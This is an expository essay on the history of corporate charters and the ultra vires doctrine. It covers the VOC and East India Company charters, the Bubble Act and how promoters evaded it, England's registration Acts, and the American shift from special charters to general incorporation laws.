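# Corporate charters, general incorporation and the ultra vires doctrine

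## What was a corporate charter, and what did it limit?

A corporation is an organisation that courts treat as a person separate from the people in it. It can own land, make contracts and go to court in its own name, and it can outlast its founders. For most of the history of corporations, setting one up required a special act of a sovereign, not just an agreement among the founders (Pollman, 2021, *The History and Revival of the Corporate Purpose Clause*). The sovereign could be a pope, a king, a parliament or, after American independence, a state legislature. It acted through a charter, the document that created the corporation and set out its purposes, powers and rules.

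The purpose stated in a charter also limited what the company could do. If a legislature chartered a company to build a bridge and the company began trading flour, courts had to decide whether its flour contracts were valid. Lawyers came to call an act outside a company's powers ultra vires, Latin for "beyond the powers"; an act within them is intra vires. Between about 1800 and 2006, England and the United States removed most of these limits for business companies, but the limits still apply to public bodies and charities.

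In a modern founding document, the purpose clause, called the objects clause in England, states the permitted business. Older charters often had no such clause, and the purpose might appear in a preamble or in the grant of a monopoly. Pollman, following the political scientist David Ciepley, traces the idea of a stated purpose to the 625 charter of the monastery of Rebais, which refers to monks praying for the church and the king. A written purpose was useful to the members as well as to the sovereign. The people in a guild or a town changed constantly and had little general corporate law to fall back on, but each new generation could learn from the charter what the property was for.

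Capacity means what a legal person is able to do in law. The founding charter of the Library Company of Philadelphia, for instance, made the company and its successors "able and capable in Law" to hold land and rents. The central question of the ultra vires doctrine is whether a corporation could do things its charter did not mention.

### A canal company opens a bank

Suppose a legislature charters a company to dig a canal between two towns, with power to take land along the route and charge tolls. The charter does not mention banking. The directors have spare cash, and with every shareholder's approval they open a bank in the company's name and take deposits. On the strict view, the company has no capacity to be a banker, so its contracts with depositors are void from the start and neither side can enforce them. The shareholders' approval makes no difference, and neither would a later vote,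 because the shareholders never had this power to give. Carpenter's *Should the Doctrine of Ultra Vires Be Discarded?* quotes the United States Supreme Court's 1891 statement that a corporation "could not make" such a contract.

Even under the strict view, courts accepted that a company had implied powers, meaning powers reasonably incidental to the purpose stated in its charter. The canal company could therefore hire masons and rent an office even if the charter did not explicitly mention either.

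Suppose the board has told the company's engineer to spend no more than £50 without asking, and the engineer orders £500 of timber for lock gates. A canal company has the capacity to buy timber, but the engineer lacked authority, which is what the company has permitted the engineer to do on its behalf. The board can cure that defect by adopting the order afterwards, whereas nobody inside the company can cure a lack of capacity that way. Even if the board objects to the order, the company will probably have to pay if the seller had good reason to think that engineers place such orders.

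An illegal act is different from an ultra vires one. If a canal company's directors send men to wreck a rival's wharf, they commit a crime, as anybody else would, regardless of the charter. Banking is lawful for those entitled to do it, so a canal company that opens a bank without authority in its charter acts ultra vires but not necessarily illegally. If a statute also forbids unlicensed banks, the company's bank would be both ultra vires and illegal. Carpenter's definition of ultra vires includes acts that break a statutory restriction on a corporation's powers, which makes the two ideas harder to separate.

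Finally, the company might dig a branch to a village that has nothing to ship, and lose money on it every year. The company had the capacity to dig the branch, the directors had the authority, and no law forbade it. The shareholders can choose better directors, but the contracts with the diggers remain binding.

### What petitioners received, and what they owed

A group of private people usually got a charter by petitioning the sovereign for certain privileges, and the sovereign decided whether to grant them and on what terms. Every charter gave the group legal personality, and many also gave it a monopoly, the right to set tolls, or eminent domain, which is the power to take private land for a public work. In return, Pollman writes, the state expected the corporation to use private money to build infrastructure or supply some other public good, and if the corporation neglected or abused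 its grant, the state could ask a court to revoke the charter in a proceeding called quo warranto.

The Dutch East India Company, or VOC after its Dutch initials, is the best-known early case. The States General, the federal assembly of the Dutch Republic, granted its charter on 20 March 1602. The preamble attributes the country's prosperity mainly to trade (Reynders and Gerritsen, 2009, *A Translation of the Charter of the Dutch East India Company*). In later passages of the preamble, quoted by Pollman, the States General invite the existing trading companies to unite for the good of all residents who might wish to take part. A board of merchants from the different regions, the Council of Seventeen, was to govern the company. The company got a monopoly of Dutch trade from the Cape of Good Hope to the Straits of Magellan (Hydro International, *1602 Charter of the Dutch East India Company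 (VOC) Online*). *Dutch East India Company*, an encyclopedia article copied on iiab.live, gives the term as 21 years and adds powers to wage war and negotiate treaties.

People often call the VOC the first modern corporation because it had transferable shares and limited liability (shareholders could lose only what they had put in). *An Admiralty for Asia* (Gelderblom, de Jong and Jonker, 2021) disputes this and describes the VOC as a hybrid of the traditional partnership and the public-private bodies the Dutch already used. Its warlike powers fit that description better than they fit the idea of an ordinary company.

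The charter that Elizabeth I gave to the English East India Company on 31 December 1600 shows the terms of the exchange more clearly. An extract on the page *Charter of the East India Company* contains her stated aims, which include the honour of the nation, the wealth of its people and the increase of navigation. The official summary at British History Online lists the terms. The Queen granted the Earl of Cumberland and 215 knights, aldermen and merchants a monopoly for fifteen years. They could buy land without limit, use a common seal, make by-laws consistent with the laws of England, and punish offenders by fine or imprisonment. They paid no customs on the first four voyages. Any other subject who sailed to the Indies without the company's licence forfeited ship and cargo, half to the company and half to the Queen.

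The charter also set detailed conditions. On each voyage the merchants could carry out up to £30,000 in foreign coin or bullion, but the Mint had to coin at least £6,000 of it first. They could ship silver only from London, Dartmouth or Plymouth. They could send six ships and six pinnaces a year with 500 mariners, unless the royal navy was putting to sea. If the charter did not prove profitable to the crown and the realm, it could be ended on two years' notice; if it did, the Queen promised to renew it for another fifteen years. The company paid little cash for the charter. Its minutes for December 1600 record about £122 in fees for the patent and its seals, not much more than the roughly £96 it spent on spirits for the voyage.

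According to Pollman, the Philadelphia Contributionship became the first American business corporation when it received its charter in 1768. Its subscribers insured one another's houses against fire, a service its founding language calls "so great and publick a good". Benjamin Franklin had organised the company in 1752, as doc.surf's *Philadelphia Contributionship* notes, so it had already insured houses for sixteen years without a charter. The charter gave it the standing of a legal person.

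A stated purpose also did not settle how to run the business. The Contributionship refused to insure wooden buildings after 1769, and by 1781 it had stopped insuring houses with shade trees, which could feed a fire. Wise or not, the decision about trees fell within its purpose of insuring houses. The Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia's *Philadelphia Contributionship* describes how subscribers who wanted to keep their trees set up a rival insurer in 1784.

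After independence, state legislatures took over chartering and created more corporations, of more kinds, than the King or Parliament had. The great majority of the business corporations they chartered before 1800 provided what people now consider public infrastructure: canals, turnpikes, bridges, aqueducts and other local services. Banks and insurance companies were fewer but still fairly common, and manufacturing companies were rather rare. Each corporation needed its own legislative act until general incorporation laws let anyone who filed the right papers form one. Legislators justified every charter by some public benefit, although Pollman points out that contemporaries argued fiercely over whether the corporations delivered any.

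### The rule from Sutton's Hospital

In England, the consequences of exceeding a charter depended on who had created the corporation. Lawyers trace the rule for corporations created by the Crown to the Case of Sutton's Hospital (1612), a dispute over a charitable foundation that is now the London Charterhouse. The challengers argued that no corporation had come into being because the hospital did not yet house anyone. The judges upheld the corporation. Sir Edward Coke, one of the judges, explained in *Part Ten of the Reports* that a corporation of many persons is "invisible, immortal" and exists only in the contemplation of the law, so a planned hospital was enough to support one.

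Coke then went through the charter clause by clause. Once the king has duly created a corporation, he wrote, it implicitly has all the other usual powers of one, such as suing, using a seal and selling property, whether or not the charter mentions them. One clause barred the governors from selling or leasing land except in a certain form. Coke wrote that this clause expressed the king's wish and was "but a precept which doth not bind in Law".

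Later lawyers drew a general rule from these remarks, and *The Powers and Capacities, and Liabilities, of Royal Charter Corporations* (Palfreyman, 2022) collects the treatises that repeat it. A corporation created by royal charter generally has the capacity of a natural person. It can validly do things that its charter does not authorise and, according to one modern textbook, even things that its charter expressly forbids. The Crown's remedy was to cancel the charter. Because cancellation would harm every member, any member could ask a court for an injunction to stop the unauthorised act beforehand. If the Crown had chartered the canal company, its depositors could therefore have sued for their money, and the company might have ceased to exist.

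A corporation created by statute had only the powers that the statute gave it, expressly or by fair implication, and any act beyond them was void. The *Dr. Steeven's Hospital Act 1729*, in the Irish Statute Book, made the governors of a hospital a corporation "for the purposes in this act contained", and under the statutory rule those words limited its powers to what those purposes required. The canal company was also subject to this rule because a legislature created it. Carpenter found no sufficient reason for treating statutory and royal-charter corporations so differently, though he conceded that the English rule was at least clear. The difference mostly affects outsiders. Under the royal-charter rule the corporation bears the risk of exceeding its powers, whereas under the statutory rule the depositor shares that risk.

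*Sutton's Hospital* is weak support for all this. The judges had to decide whether a corporation existed, and the sentence about a non-binding precept concerned a single clause on land. Coke was a governor of the hospital, and Smith (2022), in *Rethinking the History of Corporate Law and Social Responsibility*, adds that he openly left out details of the losing side's arguments. Later authorities also include qualifications. For example, a 1702 treatise quoted by Palfreyman accepted that the king could, by special words, create a limited corporation or one for a special purpose.

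Smith also read three manuscript reports of the case and found the lawyers preoccupied instead with whether the hospital was sufficiently established to be a government. Their model of a corporation was an incorporated town such as Maidstone, which had the power to make by-laws. They assumed that society would collapse without such authority, and Smith argues that this is why they expected every corporation, including trading companies, to have a public purpose.

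### Was purpose the price of the charter?

Kaja (2026), in *Essays in law and finance*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Amsterdam, offers a more commercial explanation. Incorporation was scarce and valuable, and the Crown controlled the supply, so it could demand a publicly useful purpose as part of the exchange. When incorporation became routine paperwork, the state lost this leverage and purpose clauses became vague.

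To test this, Kaja started with the Privy Council Office's list of 1,045 royal charters issued between 1155 and 2024, and found 316 of them by searching archives and writing to the institutions that held them. Kaja transcribed images of the charters with software that reads old handwriting, then checked the text by hand, using published editions where a charter was damaged or in Latin. Kaja dropped the texts that could not be verified, which left 260, and coded each one for its length, its geographic scope, whether it concerned a colonial venture, and whether it contained certain clauses. The important clauses are monopoly; penalties, which helped the holder enforce the monopoly; revocation; and expropriation, the Crown's right to claim assets, most often gold or silver, in return for the grant.

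Monopolies and penalty clauses nearly always came together (a correlation of 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match). Monopolies and expropriation clauses both became less common over time (−0.43 and −0.30), but the Crown kept writing revocation clauses into charters at about the same rate (0.02). This doesn't fit easily with a simple account of declining leverage, because revocation was the sanction that made a charter's purpose enforceable.

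Kaja then built a Charter Value Index, which gives a charter one point for each of seven features: global scope, a colonial venture, a text under 1,500 words, a monopoly, a penalty clause, no expropriation clause and no revocation clause. The average score fell from 2.77 before 1856 to 2.12 afterwards, a drop very unlikely to be due to chance. By 1856 Parliament had repealed the Bubble Act, which had restricted share companies without charters, and had allowed companies to incorporate by registering. Kaja infers that profit-seeking firms chose registration because it was cheaper, leaving royal charters to universities, professional bodies and similar institutions.

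The reading is plausible, but the index gives it less support than the size of the gap suggests. The index measures how good a charter was for its holder, not what the holder paid. The decline of expropriation clauses should have raised the average, so the fall must come mainly from the privileges, such as monopolies and their matching penalty clauses. Those two are almost a single feature, which the index scores twice. A long charter for a modern royal college with no monopoly, no colonies and neither of the Crown's two clauses scores 2, close to the later average. Kaja accepts that these data cannot directly test the conjecture that firms moved away from royal charters.

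A more basic problem is that every charter in the sample had a publicly oriented clause, so Kaja had to drop that variable. Without charters that lack such a clause, the sample cannot show what the Crown demanded in return for leaving it out. The lawyers Smith describes, who thought of all corporations as governments, would have produced the same uniformity without any bargaining. Kaja also treats the royal charter as the only route to legal personality before the nineteenth-century reforms, although Parliament could create corporations by statute.

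The sample contains 260 surviving charters, about a quarter of those known, and half of them date from 1862 or later. Educational bodies hold 107 of the charters, companies (many of them guilds) hold 45, and banks hold 5. Kaja acknowledges that the sample has survivor bias, since universities last and keep their papers, while many commercial corporations dissolved early and left few records. A hard bargain with the Crown would have mattered most to those lost companies.

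## What did the Bubble Act forbid, and how was it evaded?

In June 1720 Parliament passed a statute to stop promoters from trading as corporations without a charter, or from using an old charter for a new scheme. Lawyers later called it the Bubble Act, after the speculative companies, or "bubbles", of that year. Much of it concerned insurance, and these provisions came before the general prohibitions. They allowed the Crown to charter two companies, the Royal Exchange Assurance and the London Assurance, and barred any other company or partnership from insuring ships. Pearson (2023), in *The Bubble Act and the First Corporate Economy*, notes that the opening article justified this by the bankruptcies of existing insurers, which had ruined merchants.

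### What the text prohibited

The 1825 Act that repealed these prohibitions, *6 George 4 c.91*, recites them in full. From 24 June 1720, they covered all public undertakings "tending to the Common Grievance" of the King's subjects in their trade. They "more particularly" barred people from acting as a corporation, or issuing or transferring shares, without authority from Parliament or a royal charter. They also barred people from using a Crown charter granted for a special purpose to raise stock that the charter was not meant to authorise, and from acting under an obsolete charter, such as one that had lapsed through disuse.

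The Act declared all this illegal and void. That was harsher than the *Sutton's Hospital* rule, which left such a corporation's unauthorised acts valid. But the provision on voidness covered only raising and trading stock. A further clause made it a public nuisance to use a charter for "any such other Purpose not thereby intended", and the word "such" makes it unclear whether the clause covered other kinds of business.

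Offenders faced the fines and punishments for a public nuisance, plus imprisonment and the forfeiture of their lands and goods. A merchant whose trade suffered could sue for triple damages. A broker who dealt in the forbidden shares lost the right to work as a broker and forfeited £500, half of it to whoever informed on him.

The Act exempted undertakings that had begun before 24 June 1718. It also left people free to trade in partnership as the law already allowed, except in marine insurance. This second exemption was hard to reconcile with the ban on unauthorised shares. The Act could be read as banning all transferable shares in unchartered businesses, or only those in businesses that harmed the public. The narrower reading was possible because the Act listed the forbidden practices as examples of harmful undertakings. The courts did not settle the question for almost a century.

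### Who wanted the Act?

The Bubble Act received royal assent on 11 June 1720, before the South Sea Company's collapse. The company's shares still stood near 800 in the middle of August and collapsed in September. The Act therefore cannot have been a response to the collapse, although a common account treats it as one and Financial History (2018) still places it after a disastrous episode of speculation.

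The South Sea Company was a trading company that had agreed to take over much of the national debt by persuading the government's creditors to swap their claims for its shares. The scheme depended on a rising share price, and new companies competed for the same investors' money. In *The Bubble Act*, Harris (1994) found direct evidence in contemporary sources that the company was involved in passing the Act. Harris concludes that the Act was special-interest legislation with limited legal and economic effects. In a later chapter, *The Bubble Act, Its Passage, and Its Effects*, Harris (2000) contrasts this with the view of most legal historians, who see the Act as a reactionary attempt to hold back joint-stock companies in general (businesses whose members own transferable shares).

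Harris's explanation fits the timing and the exemption for older businesses, since Parliament restricted newer businesses most. But the government gained too. George I's ministers wanted cash from the two insurance companies, rather than the trade and shipping Elizabeth I had wanted from the East India merchants, and each company had promised £300,000 towards the debts of the King's civil government. Treasury papers in British History Online's *Volume 229* show that by October 1720 the Royal Exchange Assurance was struggling to pay and asking for a further charter, for fire insurance, to help it raise the money.

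The official reasons were different again. A royal proclamation in the London Gazette complained that the projects defrauded unwary people and drew the King's subjects away from their lawful work. Ministers may well have believed this, and it doesn't conflict with Harris's evidence. People who wanted to protect the public from new share issues could support the same clauses as people who wanted to protect the South Sea Company from competition.

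### The waterworks that bought estates

Promoters could buy an old charter instead of petitioning for a new one. A group around the promoter Case Billingsley had run a marine insurance business through two Elizabethan mining corporations, the Mines Royal and the Mineral and Battery Works. The Act gave that business, which became the Royal Exchange Assurance, its own charter, but outlawed the use of old charters for new businesses.

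The same group bought the York Buildings Company, which supplied Thames water to houses in the West End of London. Rogers (2023), in *The York Buildings Company*, puts the price at just over £7,000 in October 1719. Billingsley wanted the company for a clause in its founding Act of Parliament of 1691, which Rogers calls a charter. The clause let the company "purchase and alien lands and hereditaments" (buy and sell land). It set no limit on the amount of land and did not mention water.

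The government had a great deal of land to sell because it had confiscated the estates of Jacobites, supporters of the exiled Stuart kings, after their rising of 1715. Few Scots were willing to buy out their neighbours, but an Act of 1717 expressly let corporations bid (Cummings, 1980, *The York Buildings Company*). The Sword Blade Company had set a precedent in 1702 by buying forfeited estates in Ireland, well outside its original business. The York Buildings Company bought ten estates in 1719 and 1720 for about £308,000 before deductions, planning to use the rents to back annuities and life assurance. According to Rogers, it raised more than £1 million in stock.

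In March 1720, three months before the Act passed, the Attorney-General, Nicholas Lechmere, advised against granting the new charter the promoters had petitioned for. He reasoned that Parliament had created the company to run a waterworks, so nobody should assume that it could buy unlimited land for an unrelated purpose. Lechmere was interpreting a general power in light of a specific purpose, as later judges would when reasoning about ultra vires.

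The company carried on. In July a notice in the London Gazette told its shareholders to transfer half their stock to the company by 6 August, so that it could resell the stock at the higher price. According to Rogers, the shares rose from £90 in mid-June to almost £300 in August.

On 18 August the Lords Justices, who governed while George I was in Hanover, ordered the Attorney-General to bring writs of scire facias against four companies. Such a writ called on the holder of a royal grant to show why the Crown should not cancel the grant. The order in the London Gazette names the York Buildings Company, the English Copper Company, a Welsh copper and lead company, and the Lustring Company, which had stopped making glossy silk in 1716 but still had a charter.

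The York Buildings directors replied within a week that Parliament itself had allowed corporations to buy the estates, and that the Treasury had given them extra time to pay. They could also have pointed out that the Act's clause on misused charters mentioned only charters from the Crown, while their company got its powers from a statute. By 2 September the government had dropped the case in return for the company's promise to stay within the law. In October the company bought five more forfeited estates for about £122,000 before deductions, and by December it had revived a version of its stock scheme.

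The government could have held the company to its waterworks purpose, but it was selling the land and wanted the money. The threat of the writs did more harm to the stock market. By the end of September, York Buildings shares were almost unsaleable, and South Sea shares had collapsed with the rest. Some historians believe South Sea directors were behind the writs, though the evidence is disputed. If they were, they badly misjudged the effect on their own shares. The York Buildings Company struggled on for another century, until Parliament wound it up in 1829.

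### How to run a company without a charter

Promoters started looking for ways around the Act almost at once. *‘Mr Morice is said to appear at the head’* concerns a slave-trading company that the merchant Humphry Morice tried to launch in 1720. Morice consulted five of London's best-known lawyers about loopholes, and more than fifty potential investors wrote to him, including Robert Walpole, who soon became prime minister. Morice never formed the company, but other promoters in England and Scotland formed well over a thousand joint-stock companies, with and without charters, between 1720 and 1844.

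Suppose a hundred merchants want to insure houses against fire and cannot get a charter. Their lawyer draws up a deed of settlement, a sealed contract that every member signs. It describes the business, divides the capital into shares, and sets out what the directors may do. The members are legally partners, and the Act did not prohibit ordinary partnerships.

A partnership is not a separate legal person, so it cannot own property. The deed therefore puts the office building and the investments in the names of a few trustees, who hold them for all the members. When a trustee dies, the others carry on and appoint a replacement. A member's death would normally end a partnership, but the deed provides that the business continues.

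Members could sell their shares, but the buyer typically needed the directors' approval and had to sign the deed. Lawyers hoped these restrictions would distinguish the shares from the freely transferable stock that the Act condemned.

Liability was harder to deal with, because each partner was liable for all the firm's debts, and creditors could take his personal property to pay them. Insurance offices therefore wrote into their policies that a policyholder could claim only against the office's funds. Courts came to uphold these clauses because the policyholder had agreed to them. But a coal merchant who supplied the office on ordinary credit had made no such agreement and could pursue any member for the debt. A limit in the deed did not bind him either, because he had not signed it.

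The merchants also had trouble going to court. At common law all the partners had to sue together, and a defendant could obstruct the case by pointing out that one was missing. A member with a claim against the company had a worse problem, since he would have to sue himself as one of the partners. Courts of equity, which applied more flexible rules, sometimes let a few members represent the rest. Some companies paid for a private Act of Parliament that let them sue in an officer's name, but neither method made the company a legal person.

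The statement of business in a deed was a weaker limit than the purpose in a charter. If the directors of the fire office opened a brewery, any member could ask a court to stop them, because they had exceeded the authority the members had given them. But if all hundred members wanted a brewery, they could amend the deed and open one, because there was no separate corporation with limited legal capacity.

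### Few prosecutions, then repeal

According to Harris's *Political Economy, Interest Groups, Legal Institutions* (1997), joint-stock companies could be lawfully formed in England only by charter or Act of Parliament for 105 years. However, enforcement of the Bubble Act was weak. One prosecution is recorded from the 1720s, and there seem to have been no more until the nineteenth century. For this reason, Paul, Di Liberto and Coffman's collection *The Bubble Act* (2023) treats the Act as an "empty letter" within England, and several chapters examine whether it had more effect in Scotland, India, Africa and the Americas. Parliament had extended it to the American colonies in 1741.

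In 1808 a private individual asked the Court of King's Bench for leave to prosecute a promoter named Dodd, who was advertising shares in a paper-making company and a distillery. Dodd had told subscribers that they could lose no more than the value of their shares. Lord Ellenborough, the Chief Justice, refused, largely because nobody had used the Bubble Act for some 87 years, but he warned promoters to give up such schemes. A few years later the court considered a Birmingham company that milled flour and baked bread. A jury had found that the company benefited the town, although it hurt the local millers and bakers. The judges held the company lawful and accepted that selling shares was not criminal in itself, at least where the deed restricted transfers and the business did the public no harm.

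Unchartered companies were still not safe. During the company boom of 1824 and 1825 the courts turned against them again, and in 1825 King's Bench held that the Equitable Loan Bank was illegal under the Act. Parliament repealed the prohibitions on 5 July that year. Harris argues that neither a general turn towards free-market ideas nor concern for the public benefit is enough to explain the repeal, and that any explanation must include interest groups and the habits of the judges. The revival of the Act in court makes this persuasive, because it gave investors and promoters a reason to lobby against a statute that had previously inconvenienced few people.

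The repealing Act left the legality of unchartered companies to the common law, and judges disagreed for years about whether the common law allowed freely transferable shares. The Act also let the Crown grant corporate status without limited liability, because a charter could now make members personally liable for the corporation's debts to whatever extent the Crown thought fit.

### Registration, 1844 to 1862

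Harris (2000), in *Industrializing English Law*, finds that the legal framework of English business was "remarkably stagnant" from 1720 until 1844, while the Industrial Revolution changed the economy. Under the Joint Stock Companies Act of 1844, any company that registered its deed of settlement and supplied certain details became a corporation without needing a grant from the Crown or Parliament. New partnerships with more than 25 members had to register. William Gladstone, then in charge of the Board of Trade, promoted the Act after an inquiry into fraudulent companies. Registration was meant to protect investors by making information about companies public. Members remained liable for their company's debts.

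The Limited Liability Act of 1855 removed that burden for companies with at least 25 shareholders, if they met minimum capital requirements and put "Limited" in their name. A year later Parliament replaced both Acts with a simpler system that let seven people form a limited company with no minimum capital. The new system also replaced the deed of settlement with a memorandum of association, which set out the company's basic terms for the outside world, and articles of association, which contained its internal rules.

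The Companies Act of 1862 consolidated the system and extended it to insurance companies, which the 1856 Act had left out. Founders could choose any lawful business, and no official asked whether it would benefit the public, but they had to state the company's objects in the memorandum. Shareholders could change the articles by a three-quarters majority, but they could alter the memorandum only to change the company's name or rearrange its capital. They could not change the objects even by a unanimous vote, and the House of Lords relied on this in *Ashbury v Riche* (1875). To switch from fire insurance to brewing, the shareholders of a registered company would have had to wind it up and form a new one, whereas the members of the old fire office could have agreed to the change among themselves.

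## Why did American states stop granting charters one at a time?

In 1811, New York began letting some manufacturers incorporate by filing papers, a generation before England's Act of 1844. But New York and most other states kept granting special charters, often for decades. A special charter could give its holders an advantage over competitors, such as a monopoly or a tax exemption, and what they got depended on their standing with the legislature.

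### The Manhattan Company

Yellow fever struck New York City in 1798, and many people blamed the water supply. The next year a group led by Aaron Burr, later vice-president, asked the state legislature to charter a company that would bring in clean water. Burr also wanted a bank. ABA Banking Journal (2020) explains that he needed money and knew he could not get a banking charter openly because the rival Federalist party controlled the state government. Alexander Hamilton, the Federalists' leader in New York, had helped found the Bank of New York. *Bank of the Manhattan Company, Chartered 1799*, an early history of Burr's bank, describes control of banking as "of great strategic value" to the party in power.

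Hamilton liked the idea of a water company and helped get the bill through. Before it passed, Burr went over the assembly's draft with a small committee and added a clause that let the company use any money the waterworks did not need. It could spend this "surplus capital" on public or other stock, or in "any other monied transactions or operations" that were lawful. According to an article on the history site Bunk, no assemblyman objected on record.

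The company received its charter on 2 April 1799. The condition that its dealings be lawful did not keep it out of banking, because no laws regulated banking at the time, according to the Newman Numismatic Portal. By September it had opened a bank on Wall Street. Its charter let it raise up to $2 million, of which it spent only $100,000 on the water system, according to Financial History (2020).

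The clause did not define a surplus, so the company could decide for itself what counted as one. The early history of the bank gives the innocent explanation that nobody knew what a waterworks would cost, so the company needed permission to use whatever was left over. The cost was uncertain, but the company opened its bank within six months, long before it could have known how much money the waterworks would need.

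When the York Buildings Company used a waterworks to get into finance, the Attorney-General could argue that its power to buy land existed only to serve the waterworks. That argument would not have worked against the Manhattan Company, because the clause in its charter expressly covered money the waterworks did not need, so a challenger would have had to argue that banking was not a "monied" operation.

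Burr led the company's promoters and also sat in the assembly, so he helped draft the limits on his own company. The other legislators could have struck out the clause only if they had noticed it and guessed its purpose.

### Charters as political favours

Early banks issued paper notes that people used as money. A bank's charter was worth more if few competitors had one, and the legislature decided how many to grant. Critics complained for years that politicians held shares in corporations, and that corporations used these connections to win favours, block competitors and keep parties in power.

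In *The History and Revival of the Corporate Purpose Clause*, Pollman follows the historians Jessica Hennessey and John Wallis, who argue that states adopted general incorporation because legislatures were using valuable privileges to corrupt both politics and the economy. New York's banks illustrate the danger. If only a party's friends can open banks, those friends have a good reason to keep the party in office, and its opponents may find it hard to borrow.

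Some promoters also faced accusations of bribery. In March 1812 Governor Daniel Tompkins suspended the New York legislature for nearly two months, alleging that the backers of a new bank had tried to buy votes. The legislature chartered the bank soon after it returned.

Historians disagree about how common such bribery was. The legal historian James Willard Hurst found no support in the record for charges of large-scale corruption in the granting of special charters to businesses. Hamill (1999), in *From Special Privilege to General Utility*, reports that Hurst thought special charters lasted mainly because legislatures were inefficient. This is compatible with Hennessey and Wallis's argument, because Hurst was writing about the period when businesses could already choose a general law, and because a party can reward its allies with charters without anybody taking a bribe. Burr got his bank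 through a loophole and inattention. The reform also depended on what voters believed, and Pollman finds that many citizens came to see special chartering as corrupt and undemocratic.

In the 1830s the supporters of President Andrew Jackson took up the complaint, objecting more to exclusive privileges than to corporations themselves. In 1834 Theodore Sedgwick, one of their writers, proposed general laws under which any group could form a corporation, which would leave legislatures with no charters to sell. Martin Van Buren, who succeeded Jackson as president, had tried to get a similar law for banks in New York.

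Jackson's party did not always live up to this. Jackson vetoed a new charter for the national bank, the Bank of the United States, in 1832, but the number of state-chartered banks rose from 506 in 1834 to 901 in 1840. One historian Hamill cites describes Democrats attacking the rival Whigs' monopoly and then creating bank charters for deserving Democrats.

### The first general laws

Some steps towards general incorporation began as ways to save legislators work. Several states wrote a standard charter for turnpike companies or manufacturers and used it repeatedly, which reduced drafting and probably made the companies easier to supervise. From the early nineteenth century, some states also passed regulating acts, which set common terms for the corporations in an industry. The economic historian Eric Hilt, whom Pollman cites, explains that these acts stopped a legislature from giving one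 corporation privileges that others in its industry lacked. But founders still needed a special act to create their company, so the party in power could refuse charters to its opponents. General incorporation laws let founders form a company without a special act.

New York passed its Act of 1811 to encourage domestic manufacturing and reduce its dependence on British imports. Concern about corruption played little part. The act let people incorporate to make woollen, cotton or linen goods, among other products. It had little influence on other states. New Jersey passed a general law in 1816 but repealed it three years later, and nobody had used it.

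Two laws passed in the 1830s, both influenced by the Jacksonian campaign, started a lasting trend toward general incorporation. Pennsylvania's Act of 1836 covered only companies that made iron with coke or mineral coal. The attorney general and the governor had to examine each application, and the governor could refuse it if he doubted that the enterprise was lawful. Connecticut's Act of 1837 was much broader, covering manufacturing, mechanical, mining and quarrying companies and "any other lawful business". Pollman thinks the phrase probably left out industries that other statutes restricted, such as banking, for which founders still needed a special act.

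The words "any other lawful business" determined who could use the Connecticut Act, but they did not let a company change its business later. The founders had to specify their purpose "distinctly and definitely", and the company could not spend its funds on anything else. A company formed to make clocks could not then open a quarry, even though people could also incorporate to quarry stone.

By 1859, 24 of the 38 states and territories had passed general incorporation laws, and by 1875 more than 90 per cent had. But Hilt found that some Southern states excluded particular groups from their laws, usually people who were not white.

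### Two systems side by side

A legislature could still grant special charters after passing a general law, because it could always pass another act. Ending the practice usually took a ban in the state constitution. Iowa adopted one in 1846, a year before its first general law, but most states waited much longer.

New York's constitution of 1846 banned the legislature from creating corporations by special act, except where it judged that a general law could not achieve the corporation's objects. Several other states adopted similar wording. Hamill found that their legislatures then approved many special charters for companies that could have incorporated under the general law.

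States continued to grant special charters after the 1870s, when Hurst thought they had died out. He relied mainly on New Jersey, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, which had all banned them by 1875, but 29 of the 47 states and territories had not. Hamill and a team of law students therefore searched the new statutes of the states that still allowed special charters, from 1875 to 1996, and found 19,998 charters.

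| Period | Special charters | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1875–1886 | 6,055 | 505 |
| 1887–1893 | 5,982 | 855 |
| 1894–1903 | 4,029 | 403 |
| 1904–1915 | 1,967 | 164 |
| 1916–1975 | 1,826 | 30 |
| 1976–1996 | 139 | 7 |

The busiest year for special charters was 1889, with 1,488. Kentucky's legislature granted 572 of those, two years before a new constitution banned them. South Carolina passed its first general incorporation law in 1869 but did not ban special charters until 1970. Connecticut was an early enthusiast for general incorporation but never banned special charters. It granted 2,284 after 1875, including one in 1996.

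These figures show that legislatures were still spending a good deal of time on individual charters at the end of the nineteenth century. They do not show that most new companies still had special charters, because Hamill did not count companies formed under general laws, which were probably far more numerous. The totals also include towns and other public bodies, as well as railroads and banks, which many general laws did not cover.

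Some businesses that had a choice asked for a special charter out of habit, or because they thought it carried more prestige. Others wanted tax exemptions, monopoly rights, the power to take land, or freedom from the reports that a general law required. General laws were not enough to get rid of such privileges, though the Jacksonians had assumed they would be. Well-connected businesses could keep asking for them until the state constitution barred the legislature from granting them.

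### Why specific purposes went too

A general incorporation law could still limit each corporation to a narrow purpose. Connecticut's Act of 1837 combined easy incorporation with a strict purpose clause, as England's Act of 1862 did later. But over the nineteenth century, both shareholders and managers found narrow purposes less useful.

Henry Hansmann and Mariana Pargendler, whose work Pollman draws on, explain why purpose clauses became less valuable to shareholders. Many early shareholders were local merchants, farmers and landowners who used the company's services. A farmer might buy shares in a turnpike company because he needed the road to get his crops to market. The purpose clause assured him that the company would keep running a road, and helped protect him if a competitor or a monopolist tried to take the company over. This protection mattered less as more companies came to be owned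 purely by investors. An investor in a distant city wanted a profit, which Hansmann and Pargendler call "the fungible good par excellence", and profit from a different business was just as good.

This partly explains why shareholders did not defend purpose clauses, even though a narrow purpose protected them from directors who wanted to gamble on a business they did not understand. A narrow purpose also stopped the company from pursuing a new technology or a better market, and companies wrote broader clauses when the law let them.

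Railroads had particular trouble with charters that limited them to narrow purposes. They changed routes and merged so often that legislatures reportedly could not keep up with requests to amend their charters. The Pennsylvania Railroad had a charter for rail transport within Pennsylvania, but its leaders wanted a national network. After years of building influence in the state legislature, they persuaded it to charter a holding company, which exists to own shares in other companies. This company, soon renamed the Southern Railway Security Company, had general business purposes, and the railroad used it to buy lines outside the state.

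The Pennsylvania Railroad's own purpose clause could stay as narrow as before, because a separate company owned the new lines. This was the kind of special favour that general incorporation was supposed to end. Even a powerful railroad could not count on getting one, because opponents could add hostile amendments to a bill and governors could veto it.

After Pennsylvania banned special charters in 1874, a company that wanted wider powers had to ask for a change in the general law, which would give its competitors the same powers. According to Hennessey and Wallis, a single set of rules could not suit every organisation, so later in the century states let companies choose from more varied forms. If they are right, the Jacksonian campaign against favouritism unintentionally helped to loosen the limits on corporations, because states that could no longer make exceptions for individual companies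 relaxed the rules for all of them.

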